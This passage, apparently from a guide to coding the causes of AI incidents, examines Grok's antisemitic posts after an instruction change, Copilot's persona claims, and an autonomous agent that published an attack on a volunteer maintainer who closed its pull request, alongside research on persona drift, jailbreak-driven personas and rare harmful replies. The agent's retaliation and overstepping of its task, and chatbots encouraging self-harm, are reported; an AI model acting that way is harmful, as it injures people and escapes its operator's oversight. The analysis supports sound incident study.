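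Musk's explanation was true but incomplete. Users did ask leading questions, and excessive compliance is a fault in a chatbot, whoever exploits it. But this doesn't explain why Grok was so compliant on 8 July, since people had surely baited it before. The overnight change to its instructions explains the timing much better, although the baiting probably also increased once the first posts had spread.

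By 9 July, a careful coder could have suspected that Grok's instructions were the cause. In February, an xAI engineer blamed an employee for adding an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated topics, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that new public instructions, uploaded on 6 July, told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. An AI specialist at the Poynter Institute told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

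xAI's Friday account deserves more weight than Musk's remark, because a company has little to gain by inventing a fault of its own. One detail also fits outside evidence. The company said the change was live for 16 hours, which would end it at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, roughly when Grok began to disown its posts. Even so, only xAI has seen the ablations, and its account isn't free of self-interest. Old code that slipped in by accident is a more comfortable cause than a decision to make Grok less politically correct, and xAI had made just such a decision two days earlier. The entry for the cause could read "instructions, known" and "accidental, potential".

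The MechaHitler name soon reached users who hadn't asked for it. Willison (2025) quotes an xAI post of 15 July about Grok 4, which had just replaced Grok 3. According to the post, Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the web and could return the MechaHitler meme. For that user the behaviour is triggered, as it was when Bing found Marvin von Hagen's tweets, regardless of what other people had typed to Grok a week earlier.

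### No finding yet from regulators or courts

By early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled on what caused the July posts. The European Commission asked X about Grok's antisemitic content in September 2025, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. Its formal investigation, opened in January 2026, centres on sexual deepfakes, although a spokesman also mentioned antisemitic content when he announced it. Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* on 3 December that the outcome was still pending. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

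The French inquiry is more relevant here because it covers Holocaust denial by Grok as well as sexualised images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). In May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, xAI and others under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). These steps do not establish wrongdoing.

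Grok's developer has used the same explanation for a different problem. Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images in November 2026, and Playtech's *Companiile lui Elon Musk, date în judecată din cauza imaginilor sexuale* reports that the company blamed people who had deliberately broken its terms and tried to get round its safeguards. The states dispute that only users are to blame. Libnanews' *Grok* notes that the courts have not decided the charges. A ruling on misuse would concern liability rather than the cause field of an incident record.

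### Checking a claim of provocation

A company that says users provoked its chatbot usually holds the evidence and benefits from being believed, so a coder should treat the claim as a lead rather than a finding.

Microsoft could have made its claim much easier to check by saying which conversations it meant. Its "small number of prompts" might cover all three Copilot episodes or only the worship prompt. Fraser had published his side, so Microsoft could have pointed to the messages it considered manipulative without exposing anyone's private text. Gizmodo's reporter found two candidates by reading the conversation. If a log is private, the company could offer to release it with the user's consent.

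Outsiders need the conversation, and the company should also list what it changed in the model, the instructions and the surrounding code shortly before the event. Outsiders could not check Musk's remark of 9 July mainly because it left out these changes. A public system prompt helps, but it may not include everything the model receives, and a code change had introduced the lines that xAI blamed.

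Someone with both halves can rerun the conversation many times, with and without the provocation and with and without the recent change. Suppose a thousand runs of each combination gave these numbers of hostile replies (the figures are invented).

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 | 20 |
| Leading question | 10 | 400 |

Under the new instructions, the leading question produces 20 times as many hostile replies as the plain one, so the company could say that provocation made a large difference. A critic could say that the new instructions multiplied hostile replies to the leading question by 40. Both claims would be true, but each uses only one row or column. The ablations xAI described are a test of this general kind, but Engadget's long extract includes no counts. The Digital Trends reporter could vary only the user's side of the Copilot case, and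 he also gave impressions rather than counts.

Someone other than the company should be able to repeat the test, so the evidence must be preserved. The Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. The order came from concerns about legal compliance and doesn't give incident researchers access to the files, but a regulator could, in principle, compare xAI's account with them.

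Microsoft's claim that users provoked the SupremacyAGI persona has held up because the evidence doesn't depend on Microsoft. Users published the prompt, which contained the character, and the reports don't describe the persona appearing in response to unrelated requests. Claims of provocation have also been fair for parts of other conversations, such as Fraser's planted remark about the Joker and von Hagen's attempts to start an argument with Bing. They have failed when a company applied them to everything the chatbot did.

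Even if a company is right that a user provoked its chatbot, that settles only whether the user elicited the behavior. Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters after investigating the Copilot reports, which is hard to reconcile with blaming users alone. Until someone outside the company can check the claim, a coder can record it with its source: "steered, potential, according to Microsoft; the user disputes this". If the logs later become public, an editor can change one word instead of rewriting the cause.

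## An AI agent whose user wrote its personality file, February 2026

On 11 February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had never given it an instruction. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, often with little supervision. This agent took its personality from a text file on a machine run by an anonymous user, known in the reports as the operator, whereas the companies behind Copilot and Grok wrote those chatbots' standing instructions.

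### From a closed contribution to an attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to accounts and tools and lets it work unattended. Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that the agent responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue" by opening a pull request (a proposed code change) that offered a small speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the request.

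Shambaugh gives his reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and he had written up this issue to give beginners practice, which took him longer than making the change himself. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding.

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words and linked to it under the closed request. It began by saying that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. In a follow-up the same day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent accused him of protecting his ego and listed next steps, which included checking whether he "responds or doubles down" and documenting future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights".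 The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

In his third post on the case, Shambaugh plotted the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but someone could still have sent the software an order.

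### What the operator admits

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's fourth post, quotes much of the operator's account. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" and had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The operator had also told it to run a website and blog frequently about its work and its dealings on GitHub.

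After that, the operator claims, most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the bad reaction to its attack.

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. A third denial, as published, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", since the sentences before and after it both contain "did not", but a coder who quotes the line should note the apparent omission.

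The instruction to blog probably mattered more than the operator's account suggests. It gave the agent a place to publish and a reason to write about disputes, and "dont ask me" removed a chance for a person to stop the post.

The personality file, SOUL.md, describes the agent as "a scientific programming God!" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. The most relevant line is "Don't stand down", followed by advice not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file doesn't mention researching or attacking a critic, and some lines discourage hostility, such as "charm over cruelty". Its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole", but ends by making everything else "fair game" once private information is safe.

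Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, since it contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. While users of the DAN prompts told ChatGPT that its rules no longer applied, SOUL.md contains instructions to be bold and stubborn, traits many people would want in a colleague. It is therefore coded "steered".

### A standing file instead of a conversation

Kevin Roose steered Bing's chatbot one message at a time, whereas a personality file applies from the start of every session. A coder who read only the messages just before the attack would find a closed pull request and perhaps a short note from the operator, and might classify the incident as "triggered" or even "unprompted". To classify an agent's behavior, the coder needs to read its standing files as well as the conversation.

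The agent presumably used the same file when it dealt with other projects, but Shambaugh found no other attacks. He published the account's GitHub data, so a coder could count how often other maintainers closed the agent's pull requests and check what it posted afterwards. If, say, only one of twenty closures led to an attack, the file alone was clearly not enough to cause one.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's default version includes a line addressed to the agent, "This file is yours to evolve", and Rathbun's version kept it. Shambaugh thinks several lines look machine-written, while others contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech appeared or changed. The operator also says the agent spent time early on using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

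"Amendment" is misspelled in the free-speech line, which is one of Shambaugh's reasons for thinking that a person wrote it. That casts a little doubt on the operator's account. The file also included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any change, so if the agent did add those lines, either it didn't report them or the operator paid no attention.

If the agent wrote "Don't stand down" itself, the line counts as the system's contribution, as do the repetitive replies that kept Bing talking about love. The operator would still have contributed by leaving the agent to rewrite its own instructions unsupervised. A dated history of the file would settle who added what. Shambaugh asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator's post, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes only one version of the file.

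### Three explanations

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without an order or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He argues that the answer hardly matters because easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. That may be true for someone who fears being the next target, but the answer matters for an incident record because the remedy depends on whether the fault lay with a person's order, the personality file or the underlying system.

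His 75% also combines two explanations that a coder needs to separate.

| Explanation | Code | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | Requested | A message to that effect from before publication |
| The file made the attack likely | Steered | No such message, and many more attacks in reruns with this file than with a neutral one |
| The agent would have done it under a neutral file | Triggered | No such message, and about as many attacks with a neutral file |

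Much of Shambaugh's evidence suggests that a human did not write the posts. The agent published two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, with invented facts and the usual features of machine-written prose. But an operator who typed "write a post about this guy" would have got the same text at the same speed, so this evidence does little to show whether an operator ordered the posts.

The agent commented that it received guidance only after the attack, which supports the operator's denial. But in the same comment, the agent claimed that it had deployed itself, and it quoted guidance about not wasting "tokens arguing" that doesn't appear in the operator's account. The two sources also aren't independent, because the operator controlled the agent's machine and could post to its blog. The apology and the absence of further attacks are somewhat better evidence against a deliberate campaign.

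There is also general reason to be cautious about claims that an agent acted alone. 404 Media calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook clearly came from people. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study that put the share at 54%.

Before anyone had seen Rathbun's file, Shambaugh described how OpenClaw's default file might lead to an attack. The default tells an agent to "have opinions" and to "be resourceful before asking", and an agent could follow both instructions by writing an indignant post about a critic. That makes the third explanation plausible, but it also means the default file isn't neutral. A proper test would run the same model on the same closed request many times with Rathbun's file, the default and a blank file, then repeat the runs without the instruction to blog.

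The second explanation seems the most likely on present evidence, because the file's advice about standing firm fits what the agent did. But that fit is easy to see in hindsight, and "have strong opinions" would have suited a good technical argument just as well. A coder probably can't justify a stronger label than "steered, potential".

### What an investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out a framework for cases of this kind. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes and sorts those causes into three groups.

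System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). In this incident, they include whatever in the models' training allowed them to write a personal attack, and OpenClaw's default of inviting agents to edit their own files.

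Contextual factors are the task, tools and information specific to a particular job. Here, the task included the operator's instructions to blog and to reply without asking. The tools included a website and a GitHub account that the agent could post to without approval, and the information included Shambaugh's reason for closing the request.

SOUL.md doesn't fit neatly into either group. It works like a system prompt, but Ezell and colleagues define a system prompt as something the developer provides, and the agent can rewrite SOUL.md. They accept that the two groups overlap and advise analysts to choose whichever points to a useful correction. The default text could therefore go under system factors, since OpenClaw's developers could change it, and the operator's additions under the task.

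Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or action, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind. The agent appears to have made an error of understanding when it treated a rule about human contributors as one man's prejudice, and an error of decision-making when it published an attack when it could have appealed to the other maintainers. It published the post competently, apart from some confusion about which folder the post belonged in.

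To test any of this, investigators need three kinds of record: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools.

| What the framework asks for | What is public about Rathbun |
|---|---|
| System and user prompts | One version of SOUL.md and a few short messages, all supplied by the operator |
| External information given to the model | The GitHub discussion, but no log of what the agent read about Shambaugh |
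| The model's reasoning traces | None |
| Responses, actions and timestamps | GitHub activity and blog posts |
| Scaffolding logs and a history of changes | None, including for SOUL.md |
| Model version and settings | Unknown |
| Tools, permissions and errors | An outline from the operator |

Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, might show whether the agent was following "Don't stand down" or an order. Ezell and colleagues warn that such traces don't always reflect how a model reached its output. The operator's messages from before the attack would be more useful, but they are the easiest records for the operator to withhold or alter.

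The framework relies on developers and deployers to keep these records, but here the deployer was one anonymous person. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Each provider may have held part of the log, possibly only briefly. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic, for example, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a policy violation.

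### The person attacked had no part in the elicitation

Shambaugh's decision to close the request passes the but-for test, since the agent would have had nothing to write about without it. But he wasn't using the agent, and maintainers routinely turn down contributions. A coder can mention the closure as the trigger for the attack without treating it as provocation.

The operator's precautions, such as running the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, protected the operator. As for other people, the operator wrote in a post quoted on Hacker News, "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account." Shambaugh had closed the pull request, but that did not prevent the attack.

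A commenter on the same forum, evidently Shambaugh, wrote that the affair had "completely upended" his life but probably wouldn't do lasting damage. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* is more sceptical about the case, but an editor still has more evidence when a named person publicly reports harm than with most requested personas.

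The database accepted the case as *Incident 1373* (2026). The entry lists Shambaugh among those harmed and SOUL.md among the implicated systems. It therefore records that the personality file existed, whereas the entries for Bing don't mention Roose's questions. But the description omits the file's instructions to the agent. It also states that the agent posted about Shambaugh after "his GitHub pull request was closed", which wrongly implies that the request was Shambaugh's.

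The entry lists an unknown person and MJ Rathbun itself as deployers. Listing the agent as its own deployer repeats the claim in its confused comment and makes the operator's part look smaller. If an editor adds "steered, potential" to the description, the description should also include "by the operator", or readers may assume Shambaugh did the steering.

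## Experiments on how much provocation a persona needs

MJ Rathbun's case still needs a test with and without the personality file. Researchers have run similar experiments on chatbots, often with simulated users. The results give a rough idea of how hard a user has to push before a model leaves its usual character.

### Counting replies instead of reading one

In the basic method, a researcher picks a behaviour, such as threatening the user, and defines it narrowly enough that two graders would usually agree on whether a reply shows it. The researcher then writes several versions of the user's messages that push for the behaviour to different degrees, such as a plain question, a leading one and an outright request for the character. The researcher sends each version to the same model many times, in a new conversation each time, keeping the system prompt and temperature the same. A grader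 who doesn't know which version produced a reply marks whether it shows the behaviour. The rate for each version is the share of its replies marked as showing the behaviour, and the difference between two rates is the effect of the extra pushing.

The grader is usually another language model, because it is impractical for people to read a hundred thousand replies. In tests built with its Bloom tool, the AI company Anthropic defines the "elicitation rate" as the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of a behaviour. A run that scores 6 therefore counts the same as one that scores 0, and a different cutoff would give different rates.

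Even when a test produces no threats, the true rate may be above zero. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies would still produce no threats about 5% of the time.

The clearest numbers are for requested personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three downloadable models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 1,100 prompts that each combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone. The instruction therefore made harmful replies at least 14 times as common in every model. But these instructions came from a collection of jailbreaks designed to work, so a casual request to "play a villain" would probably have less effect.

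### Topics that move a model out of character

A user can also move a model out of character without requesting one, and for that Lu and colleagues built a gauge. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the average activations while each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again while it answered as itself. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

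v = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations across the roles)

The position of a reply along this direction shows how close the model was to its normal assistant character when it wrote the reply.

They then had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested models stayed in the assistant range in coding and writing but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The pattern was the same for all three tested models and all three simulated users, none of which was attempting a jailbreak.

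The kind of message a user sent mattered more than the earlier conversation. The researchers could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would land from the meaning of the user's message alone, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it would move from the previous reply. Replies tended to land far from the assistant persona when messages pushed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its existence felt like, asked for a particular literary voice or confided emotional distress. Technical questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept the model in its assistant persona. Kevin Roose's questions about a shadow self belong with the first group and his request for help with a rake belongs with the second, although nobody has measured Bing's model this way.

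A person who confides in a chatbot isn't steering it. If such a message sets off strange behaviour, "triggered" is the right code, even though the conversation may look intense to an outsider. A coder who treats every emotional conversation as provocation would miscode these cases, probably most often for the users at greatest risk.

Drift away from the assistant only partly predicts harmful answers. In another test, the researchers asked a model to play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful question, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

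The most useful experiment for attribution kept the user's messages fixed and changed the model. Lu and colleagues set a lowest allowed position, τ, on the axis and corrected the activations h whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If it is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the correction raises it to τ. Capping Qwen and Llama this way cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. In one replayed conversation, a simulated user in distress said they wanted to leave the world behind. In response to the same words, the ordinary Llama endorsed the idea, whereas the capped one recognised a sign of serious distress.

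This may not hold for commercial chatbots. The three tested models are fairly small, none reasoned at length before answering (the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode), and the users were simulated.

### Does a long conversation do it alone?

Microsoft blamed long sessions for much of Bing's behaviour, and some research finds that models lose their assigned character as a conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. The suspected cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt makes up less and less of the text the model attends to, until the conversation outweighs it.

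That mechanism weakens any persona set by the system prompt, pleasant or not. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked requested personas for 100 turns in three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over time, the sarcastic persona became less adversarial and the cold one became warmer, the reverse of what Microsoft described. Long sessions seem to weaken the original instructions, and the behavior that replaces them depends on the model's training and on what the user and the model have been writing.

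A good test of length needs a control that is equally long but has no meaningful content, such as the filler text used in *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming work, from 29 volunteers. At various points in a session, they copied the model's full context, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. They did the same with the filler text. A grading model scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift was the filler score minus the real-session score.

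In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.30 points from a filler control of the same length, so length can't explain the gap. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Text from an unrelated session produced a similar shift, so the cause seems to be real work in general rather than anything one user did.

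This appears to contradict Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed in character while coding. But Lu and colleagues measured activations in simulated chats of 15 turns, while *ContextEcho* measured the wording of answers in much longer sessions of agent work. The drift *ContextEcho* found is also too mild to be filed as an incident. For example, a model that would normally say it has no preferences names Python as its favourite language.

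The size of the effect is also uncertain. When models from five families graded the answers, their average scores differed even on whether the drift was positive or negative, and for two of the graders the combined result was indistinguishable from zero. The graders agreed more closely on how the models ranked. A later run on models from September 2026 found strong drift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6, so a rate measured on one model can't be assumed to apply to another, even one of the same generation.

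### What users and chatbots each contribute

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real users rather than simulated ones. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior and had a language model apply them. On a sample of messages, the model's codes matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

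About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message.

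The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. The logs contain 69 messages with suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They did worse with violent thoughts towards others, which they discouraged in only 16.7% of cases. (The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%.)

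One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A coder who saw only the first messages would code the persona as "requested". But once the user stopped treating the character as fiction, the original request was weak evidence of what they wanted from the later replies. The code should change at that point, if the coder can find it in the log.

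Counts like these don't show who was driving the conversation. A follow-up on the same users' logs, by Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two sides. In their statistical model, each delusional message gives later messages a push that fades with every turn:

push after t turns = β · exp(−λt)

β is the initial strength and λ the speed of fading. Pushes from several messages add up. The strengths and averages below are in log-odds, a scale on which 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

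| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half is gone | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but most of that effect faded within a turn or so. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a weaker but longer-lasting effect. On average, they roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply, while the user's messages raised those odds by about a quarter. This resembles the love stage of Roose's conversation, in which Bing kept returning to a theme after he had stopped encouraging it.

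The table describes which messages tended to follow which, but this doesn't prove that one caused another. If a conversation stays on one subject for an hour, the chatbot's replies will resemble each other partly because of the subject, and the model may count some of that resemblance as self-influence. All 19 people had also come to harm, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often similar conversations end well. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment that manipulated a chatbot's behaviour to draw people into delusions would be unethical. This weaker evidence may therefore be all there is for the most serious incidents.

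### Replies too rare for an ordinary test

A model that misbehaves once in a million conversations will pass almost any test before release. To address this, researchers mainly either search for the messages that trigger the behaviour or estimate its rate from a smaller sample.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, took the first approach in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). According to the abstract on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the lab trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in plain English, and tested them on models such as Llama and Qwen. The result is only a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows the behaviour, because the search may miss prompts that work better. Realistic prompts make the method useful for incident records, since a string of gibberish that breaks a model reveals little about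 what an ordinary user might run into.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) describe the lab's later catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour found by automated methods. They note that such behaviours have become harder to find as models improve and often appear only after widespread use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took the second approach. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. Someone who samples a query once gets a yes or no, but someone who samples it hundreds of times can tell a query with a 1% chance from one with almost none. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is

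1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to produce the unwanted behavior, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They converted each probability p to the score −log(−log p) and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. The points fell close to a straight line, which they could extend to a much larger number of queries.

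Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts that assigned it different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. In that experiment, their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they assume that the queries after release resemble those in the test. That assumption would quickly fail if users read about a strange reply in the news and tried to reproduce it.

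Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, and one in a million contains a threat that nobody asked for. That is an average of ten threats a day, and a day without any would occur about once in 22,000 days, or 60 years. Yet a company that tried 1,000 conversations before launch would have had only a 0.1% chance of seeing a threat.

Gemini's message telling a student to die could have been an event of this kind. *Model diff amplification*, Goodfire's research note on finding such failures earlier, lists the message among striking examples of rare behaviour discovered only after release. Google hasn't published how often such replies occur, so this is only a possibility, but an unprompted reply can happen without a hidden instruction or a hoax.

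With an average risk of one in a million, the risk may be the same in every conversation or concentrated in a few.

| | Same risk everywhere | Risk concentrated in a few conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at risk per day | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a threat in each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected threats per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a threat in 300 reruns of an affected conversation | 0.03% | 95% |

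Rerunning the affected conversation can help distinguish a triggered threat from an unprompted one, which daily totals can't do. If the student's coursework produced a threat in 1% of reruns, something in it must have triggered the model, even if no reader could identify what, and "triggered" would be the better code. If 300 reruns produced no threats, the coursework probably wasn't much of a trigger, and the "unprompted" code would stand.

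### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that researchers who coax odd behaviour out of AI systems have learned as much as they think. They focus on research into "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

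Much of the evidence on chatbot personas can be criticized as anecdotal or anthropomorphic. Roose's conversation with Bing is an anecdote, though a long and well-documented one, and so is a screenshot of DAN. Readers who call Bing jealous are using a word meant for people to describe text.

Measuring rates against controls addresses the concern about anecdotes. Lu and colleagues asked the same harmful questions with and without a persona, and Ding and colleagues compared real sessions with filler, so neither result depends on one memorable reply. *Propensity Inference*, a paper by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues on the institute's own site, goes further by varying 12 features of a model's situation and estimating how much each one changes the model's tendency to do things nobody authorised. It also takes steps against circular analysis, the mistake of choosing a hypothesis and testing it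 on the same data.

Controls do less to address the other two complaints. A grading model that labels a reply "hostile" may attribute human traits as readily as ape researchers did, and the disagreement among graders in *ContextEcho* suggests that the label sometimes depends on which grader applies it. The theory is even weaker. The Assistant Axis is a start, since moving a model along it changes the model's behavior. But Ding and colleagues couldn't reproduce the drift they had measured in a model's answers by steering it along one such direction. Anthropic, which runs many tests of this kind, called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature" in describing a 2025 joint exercise with OpenAI. A coder can reasonably rely on a large difference between two rates but should be wary of a small one.

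### Why an incident often can't be replayed

The general studies can't establish what happened in a particular incident. Rerunning that conversation would test this directly, but the company may since have withdrawn the model or changed its instructions, as xAI did with Grok after 16 hours. *the alignment problem is upstream of the model* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025 and later promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models. That makes a replay possible in principle, but only for people to whom the company gives access.

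Logs are also often incomplete. Moore and colleagues couldn't tell which model nine of their 19 participants had used, and they warn that chat logs often don't cover a user's whole history. A rerun without the user's saved memory or the web pages the chatbot had read doesn't reproduce the original conversation. Agents have more to record, since a coding agent's state can include half-finished tool calls and files under edit. Ding and colleagues made copies that kept the full context at a given moment, but nobody has published such a copy for Rathbun.

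Even with the original model and a full log, an investigator has to decide what to hold fixed when rerunning a conversation. One option is to keep everything before the final reply, including the chatbot's own earlier replies, and resample only that reply. This estimates how likely the reply was once the conversation had reached that point. To estimate how likely the user's messages were to lead to that point at all, the investigator can send them in order and let the chatbot answer each one afresh.

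The two can differ a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that Bing declared its love in 60% of reruns that started just before the declaration, but in only 2% of those that started from Roose's first message. Both rates would be right, because Bing itself wrote much of the text that made the declaration more likely.

The second option is also weak because people react to what they read. If Bing had answered the question about its shadow self with a joke, Roose wouldn't have asked the same follow-up questions, and his recorded messages would soon stop making sense. Lu and colleagues report that replaying exact user messages didn't dramatically disrupt their conversations. It would probably disrupt a quarrel more, since each side responds to the other's last insult. An investigator could have another model play the user and adapt to the new replies, but the test would then measure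 how that model pushes a chatbot rather than how the real user did.

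## How far provocation should reduce attribution to the system

Reruns can show how much a user's messages raised the odds of a threat, but a coder still has to decide what to put in the cause field. Even with perfect figures, one coder might name the user as the cause, another might name the system as if the user had typed nothing unusual, and a third might record the provocation and the system's failure separately.

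### Transfer, no discount or separate fields

The argument for attributing an incident to the user instead of the system is strongest when the user requested the persona. A user who asks a chatbot to play a tyrant has chosen the character and the subject, and can end the conversation at any time. Without the request, the behaviour nearly disappears, as it did in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. Courts use a related idea, that one person's deliberate act can end the responsibility of someone who acted earlier.

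Supporters of a transfer also worry that if a requested threat counts against the system, anyone can easily manufacture incidents, perhaps to embarrass a competitor. A company that wants a clean record may then make its chatbot refuse to write threats for novelists as well as pranksters.

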